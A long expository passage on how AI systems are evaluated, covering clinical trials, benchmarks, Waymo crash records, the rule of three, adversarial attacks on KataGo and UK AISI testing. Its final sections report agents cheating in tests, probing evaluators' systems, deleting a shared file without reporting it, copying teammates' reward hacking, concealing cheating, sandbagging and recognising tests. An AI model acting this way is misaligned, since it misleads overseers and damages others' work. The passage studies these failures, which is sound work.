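A later Michigan study of the original model, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, suggests how a sepsis model can look better than it is. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent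 skill probably came from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. As with the pneumonia model, testing on more held-out records from the original hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

### A randomised trial of mammography

Wong and Kamran compared predictions with records, whereas the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening tested what happens when doctors use a system. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening.

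In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

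| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the 12% fall as non-significant.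 It also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. Because radiologists are scarce, getting the same results with much less reading would already be a good reason to use the software.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but may overstate the benefit to women. The AI group's sensitivity of 80.5% can be calculated from the table as 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement over standard screening came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, finding them raised sensitivity without helping those women. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a cancer that would never have caused harm could also fit that description. Fewer advanced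 cancers in later years would be better evidence of a benefit.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Even with that many women, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how the network analyzes a mammogram. The trial also tested radiologists and software working together, as Hatherley and colleagues would want.

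However, the result applies to the software the researchers tested, version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on stored scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. With the newer version, fewer of those cancers would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version therefore looks at least as good, but the trial is only indirect evidence for it. Enrolment in MASAI ended in December 2022 and the final results came out in January 2026, so a new trial for every version is hardly practical.

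### Doctors and AI on simulated cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, beat doctors by a much wider margin in a study that *Science* published in October 2026, but the patients were simulated. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as a simulated panel of clinical experts. An "orchestrator" selects the panel's questions and tests, and the system revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

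EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation worked in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or AI system started with a summary of two or three sentences, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper had the full case file and revealed only what the participant asked for. If a participant ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because answering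 "not available" would have suggested that the participant was on the wrong track. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judging model on only five, usually because they thought it was too strict.

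The choice of cases is a bigger limitation than the scoring. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, and Nori and colleagues point out that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone could do well on these cases and still lead to needless biopsies for many healthy people. The later emergency cases are more typical of ordinary practice, but they are still simulations.

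The doctors' scores also depended on their working conditions, since access to references raised their score on the complex cases from 22% to 36%. In the 2025 version, the doctors were generalists who worked alone through a chat window, without search engines or colleagues. In practice, they might have referred such patients to specialists. EconoTimes notes that the 2026 comparison did not include specialist teams either, and that simulated cases cannot show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently.

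Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School have already tested a different system, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the records of past emergency department patients (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). At triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for a physician. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise because the model and the physician diagnosed the same patients. The model saw only text, and its answers did not affect anyone's care. The study is better evidence of how well the model reads real records than tests on simulated patients are, but it cannot replace a trial like MASAI.

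### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. It has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. A high score on a test called "medical reasoning" might reflect reasoning, recall of textbook facts, or familiarity with multiple-choice exams. The margin of error does not help distinguish these, because it only indicates how the model would do on more questions of the same kind.

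HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues tested models on five parts of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list early, when they must decide what to rule out. A benchmark that scored only final answers, as the MAI-DxO accuracy figures do, would not directly reveal this weakness.

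Andrew Bean and colleagues recruited 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks and published the results in 2025. They found that many benchmarks are meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but lack clear definitions of them. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Some tests also measure several skills at once. If a logic puzzle requires an answer in a complicated format, a model can solve the puzzle and still fail by getting the format wrong. The reviewers recommend that designers define the ability they want to measure, separate it from other skills, choose representative questions and explain why the score supports their claim.

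Benchmarks are still useful despite these faults. A developer who wants to know whether a new model handles a company's support requests better than the old one can test both on a sample of those requests, which mostly avoids the validity problem. The problem is most serious when people draw a general conclusion, such as "this model reasons like a doctor", from a narrow set of questions.

### Test questions in the training data

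Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are also available. If the test questions and answers end up in the training data, the test is no longer held out. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions of a certain kind, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

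Adding more questions with the same share of leaks would only make the wrong figure more precise.

To measure this effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote a new set of school arithmetic problems in 2024, matching the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to show larger drops, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so a high score is not necessarily due to a leak.

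Nori and colleagues ran a similar check using dates. They set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal had published after the models' training data ended. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on these than on the full set, which is good evidence that memorisation did not produce the 2025 results. But the check does not work for later models, whose training data may include those cases. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping test questions secret, but outsiders then cannot check whether the questions measure what the developers claim.

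## Records of systems in use

Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data. A record of real use avoids this problem, because the requests come after training, and it also covers the cases people care about. But serious failures are usually rare, so a long run without one can prove less than it seems to.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any value of p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value it leaves standing is the solution of

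(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials alone are not enough to establish that.

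The rule also gives the number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is below p, which is about 3/p if none fail. If one fails, the number rises to about 4.7/p.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this arithmetic decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating the rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy running continuously.

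*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

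Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough. In one program Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over a handful of fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so testers spend increasingly long finding faults that cause fewer failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

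Systems that act rarely and that people can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system made one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would drop to 1.3 years. Flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, do not qualify. An AI system that advises on occasional high-stakes decisions might qualify, but someone has to judge whether each test answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing the answer.

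For cars, the standard figures come from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three then gives

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the result would hold only if the cars caused no deaths. Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would have to drive roughly 6 billion miles to have an even chance of distinguishing the difference from random variation. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before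 a company puts its cars on the road.

### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three ignores everything except the trials. A Bayesian calculation can include other evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, and then updates those probabilities in light of the results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the chance that a system will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ clean hours, is

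((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers a and b describe the prior. For someone who starts with no opinion, a is 1 and b is 0, and the chance is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, that person should give the system a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000.

In this formula, b works like hours of failure-free running that the observer credits to the system in advance. Suppose an engineer can test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that it will then run for a million hours without failing. With a equal to 1, b must be 999,000, so the engineer must already believe the odds are nearly even before the test starts.

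Priors are more useful when the target is less extreme. If experts are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but have no idea how bad it is if they are wrong, the worst case is that it always fails when they are wrong. The chance of failure on the first use is then about 1%. A thousand trials without a failure would practically rule out a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next use would be about 1 in 73,000, even under the least favourable assumption that still fits the results. Someone who began with no opinion would put it at about 1 in 1,000 after the same trials.

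The conclusion then depends on whether the experts are justified in being 99% sure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini are wary of claims based on a developer's good track record. If all ten products made with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12. The chance of failure is then about 8%, far higher than one in a billion.

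In other branches of engineering, they say, confidence in a new design comes partly from well-understood theory, as in Alex John London's example of bridges, and partly from safety margins. A structure that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one, but software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easier one. Trained networks have the same problem and also lack well-understood theory. Without theory to supply a strong prior, users need a much longer record of the system in use.

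### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, now has a record of about the length that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published comparisons imply these approximate counts:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
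|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Even allowing for random variation in a count as small as three, the reduction in serious crashes is at least about 85%. The count could rise, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

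The human crash rates come from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

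The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also counts drunk and distracted drivers among the humans. Including them is reasonable for judging how Waymo changes the safety of today's roads, but the comparison does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but it publishes the data, and an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles went through peer review as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.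 The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The institute's researchers had to judge from each crash report whether a person would have called the police, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage.

These results don't settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that they match people. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths and does not report them separately. The fall in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely if the two have similar causes. That is a sensible assumption for human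 drivers, because speeding and drinking cause both, but a software fault could in principle cause a few very severe crashes and hardly any milder ones.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters can build a useful record much faster. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares Google DeepMind's model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through 6 September of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The center ranks the model among its best tools.

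Forecasters learn within days how far each prediction was from the storm's actual path. Everyone can agree on that path, and it cannot have been in the model's training data. Forecasters can also run a new model alongside the old ones on the same storms, without acting on its output until they trust it.

Forecasters also have an easier question to answer when they measure a model's average error. Every forecast has some error, so each one helps to measure the average, whereas almost every car journey ends without a crash and reveals little about the rate of fatal ones. Rare disasters are as difficult for forecasters to measure as they are for everyone else. Suppose a season has fifteen storms and the model gets none of them badly wrong. Forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, so it is safer to count storms than forecasts. Fifteen storms without a bad failure show only, with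 95% confidence, that the model fails badly on fewer than about 18% of storms.

### Updates and new roads

A record describes the system that produced it, but developers keep changing their systems. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare. It says it evaluates each new version separately before release. Pooling is a fair way to measure the company's effect on road safety so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

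If a new version has driven a million miles without a serious crash, by the rule of three its rate of serious crashes could still be as high as 3 per million miles, about 14 times the human rate of 0.21. It would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so a version used across the fleet could reach that total within weeks. No version is likely to stay unchanged long enough to show the same for deaths.

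Miles driven by the old version are still some evidence about the new one if the two are similar. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs, and that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. Retraining makes similarity harder to judge because it can change all of a network's weights at once.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to confirm a fix. Its cars sometimes stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo attributed this to software that prioritized keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped. It updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now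 did better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after the update. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB are examining others from January 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November 2026 whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update.

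New places cause similar problems. Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeways. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall after cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

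Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the eleven incidents and that the cars hit nothing. A count of crashes, even on freeways, would therefore have missed them. The regulators were right not to wait for a crash, because a car that drives into a work zone endangers the workers there even if it hits no one.

A long record can contain little evidence about rare conditions, even when all of it comes from the same place. If one trip in a thousand involves flooded streets, then 10 million trips without a failure include only 10,000 in floods, and the failure rate in floods could still be 3 in 10,000. Some conditions are missing altogether. The cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow, so even a perfect record there would be no evidence about driving in a blizzard.

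### Unnoticed and shared failures

The rule of three assumes that people notice and report every failure. If they report only a fraction d of failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate after n uses with no reported failures is 3/(d × n). For example, if they report one failure in ten, the upper bound after 10,000 uses without a report is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

Car crashes are relatively hard to miss, and American rules require driverless-car companies to report them, but IIHS notes that the companies do not have to report how far they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its competitors do not, so nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates. When a chatbot gives plausible but wrong medical advice, users may notice only a very small share of the errors, and they may have no good way to estimate that share. A hospital can estimate it better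 by having doctors check a random sample of the system's answers, including ones nobody has complained about.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Human drivers make different mistakes, but every car running the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so one unfamiliar situation can cause many cars to fail. Paoletto reports that three Waymos entered a single construction closure near Burlingame. A million trips along familiar streets may therefore amount to far fewer than a million independent tests.

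Using a second system to check the first helps less than one might expect. Suppose two systems each fail on 1 case in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on 1 case in a million. But some cases are harder than others. If all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of cases, each system fails on a tenth of those, and both fail on a hundredth of them if their failures are independent within that group. That is 1 case in 10,000 overall, a hundred times the rate for fully independent failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently.

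## Deliberate searches for failure

A tester can go looking for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in use. The tester picks inputs that seem likely to make the system fail, sees what happens and uses the result to pick the next ones.

A deliberate search can find failures much faster than random sampling. Suppose a system fails on one of a billion possible inputs. Testing 10,000 random inputs gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. But if each test shows which half of the remaining inputs contains the failure, the search takes about 30 tests, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. Real searches rarely get hints that good, but even weak hints help a lot.

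A random sample of real cases can be used to estimate how often the system fails in use. A search cannot provide that estimate, because the tester chose the inputs for being difficult. But one successful search proves that a failure exists and provides an example that others can check. If the search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because the inputs are not a random sample of the cases in use. Ten thousand failed attacks show only that the method found no failure with that much effort. In the example, a tester who followed a wrong hint at the first step would search half a billion inputs that contain no failure.

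### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human.

KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue, and KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. It learned by playing against itself, with training equivalent to more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Researchers had reason to expect self-play to remove weaknesses, since a program that plays itself should exploit its own mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit.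 Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

Their attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. An attacker that always loses learns slowly, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

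A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. With KataGo's search turned off, this worked in 99.9% of games, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. Because a sceptic could call this a technicality of the scoring, the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule that prevented such passes and trained a new attacker.

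The new attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched network, the attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

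The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. But human experts learned its strategy and used it to consistently beat KataGo and other superhuman programs without help from a computer.

The search measured what game theorists call exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than it could against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. Any attacker that wins gives a minimum value, but the true value could be higher no matter how many attackers fail.

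### Defences that worked until someone attacked again

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The improved program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against this version for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also tried a more thorough defence of their own, which took nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo.

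| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo is superhuman at all of these settings. The 91% attack was new. It got KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones for no benefit, and it did not involve rings. The other attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not carry over what it had learned from one to the next. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the compute that went into the defended program. Ring attacks also beat a Go program that Tseng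 and colleagues built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, so the original architecture was not the cause.

The defences helped somewhat. The original attacker won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 positions per move, and its successor won 65% against the December 2023 network. But anyone who tested the defended program only against the original attacker would have thought the problem was solved.

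These failures matter little to someone who plays KataGo for practice, because an ordinary opponent doesn't spend weeks training against a frozen copy of it. The worst case matters more when people have a reason to look for it, as some of the many users of general-purpose models do.

### What a general-purpose model is able to do

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, or could evade human control, if it or its user tried. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run such tests since November 2023. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

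Some tests are question sets that the institute also gives to human experts. In others, the model has to break into a simulated computer network or carry out a long task on its own. In "uplift" studies, some people attempt a task with a model's help and others with only the internet.

Models completed just over 10% of the cybersecurity tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level at the start of 2024, and about half by late 2025. Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In one uplift study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

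As with Go, a success is more informative than a failure. A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better instructions or tools. AISI reports that the best scaffolds, the software built around models, at one point raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. A model can therefore fail a test before release and pass it months later with the same weights. AISI acknowledges that its results may underestimate what models can do.

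A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of any model doing it unprompted.

### Red-teaming

Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add other safeguards around them. In red-teaming, people try to get past these protections so that the developer can fix the weaknesses before someone else exploits them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so the effort an attack took was more informative than whether the system could be broken. For some categories of harmful request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes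 this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

That is a real improvement, because a safeguard that takes an expert hours to break will stop many people who lack the skill or patience. But the figure measures how long AISI's team took with the methods it knew, and a better method could shorten that time without any change to the model.

Public contests bring in more people and ideas. The AI security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long challenge with AISI in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate in its newest contest ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant.

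Even 0.3% is a high rate against someone who can keep trying. If attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Attempts to break a safeguard are not really independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each one and an unskilled attacker may repeat the same mistake. Developers can also block an account that keeps trying. Still, a failure rate that would be excellent for accidental errors may be poor for a safeguard that people attack deliberately.

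### When the rules get in the way of the goal

A model that could do harm may never be inclined to. Behaviour tests measure what a model does when it has a choice. Testers usually give it a goal, then make the permitted way of reaching it slow, difficult or impossible. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), for example, uses models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and tests whether they sabotage safety research.

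Cheating is the most common failure of this kind. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or is outside the task. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI infers that the details of training matter more than capability.

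In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and tried to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage, but it triggered a security alert.

When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI used another language model to review the runs and treats the resulting counts as minimums, since the reviewer may have missed some cases.

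In December 2026, Gray Swan published a wider comparison of 20 models doing ordinary tasks. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

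| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be chance, and a company choosing an agent has good reason to consider it. The small differences near the top are less reliable, because each figure is an average over repeated runs of only 25 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Even a model that never cheated in any of the 25 could, at the 95% confidence level, still cheat in up to about 11% of similar scenarios.

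Low rates for single agents may not hold for groups either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Most agents copied the teammate's work even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

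Cheating also undermines capability tests, because a model can appear to have a skill when it has only found a way around the task. To prevent this, AISI reads the records of its tests by hand. It says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but this assurance rests on a search that found no such cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face from a supposedly secure test environment, which shows that a test can stop measuring what its designers intended (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

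### Models that recognise a test

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about AI testing and can detect when a situation looks staged. This recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a likely test, its good test results do not carry over to actual use.

Evaluation awareness has grown with training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn compares two snapshots of a model from the same training run. The early one showed signs of awareness in 2% of cases and the late one in 20.6%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a much higher rate for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

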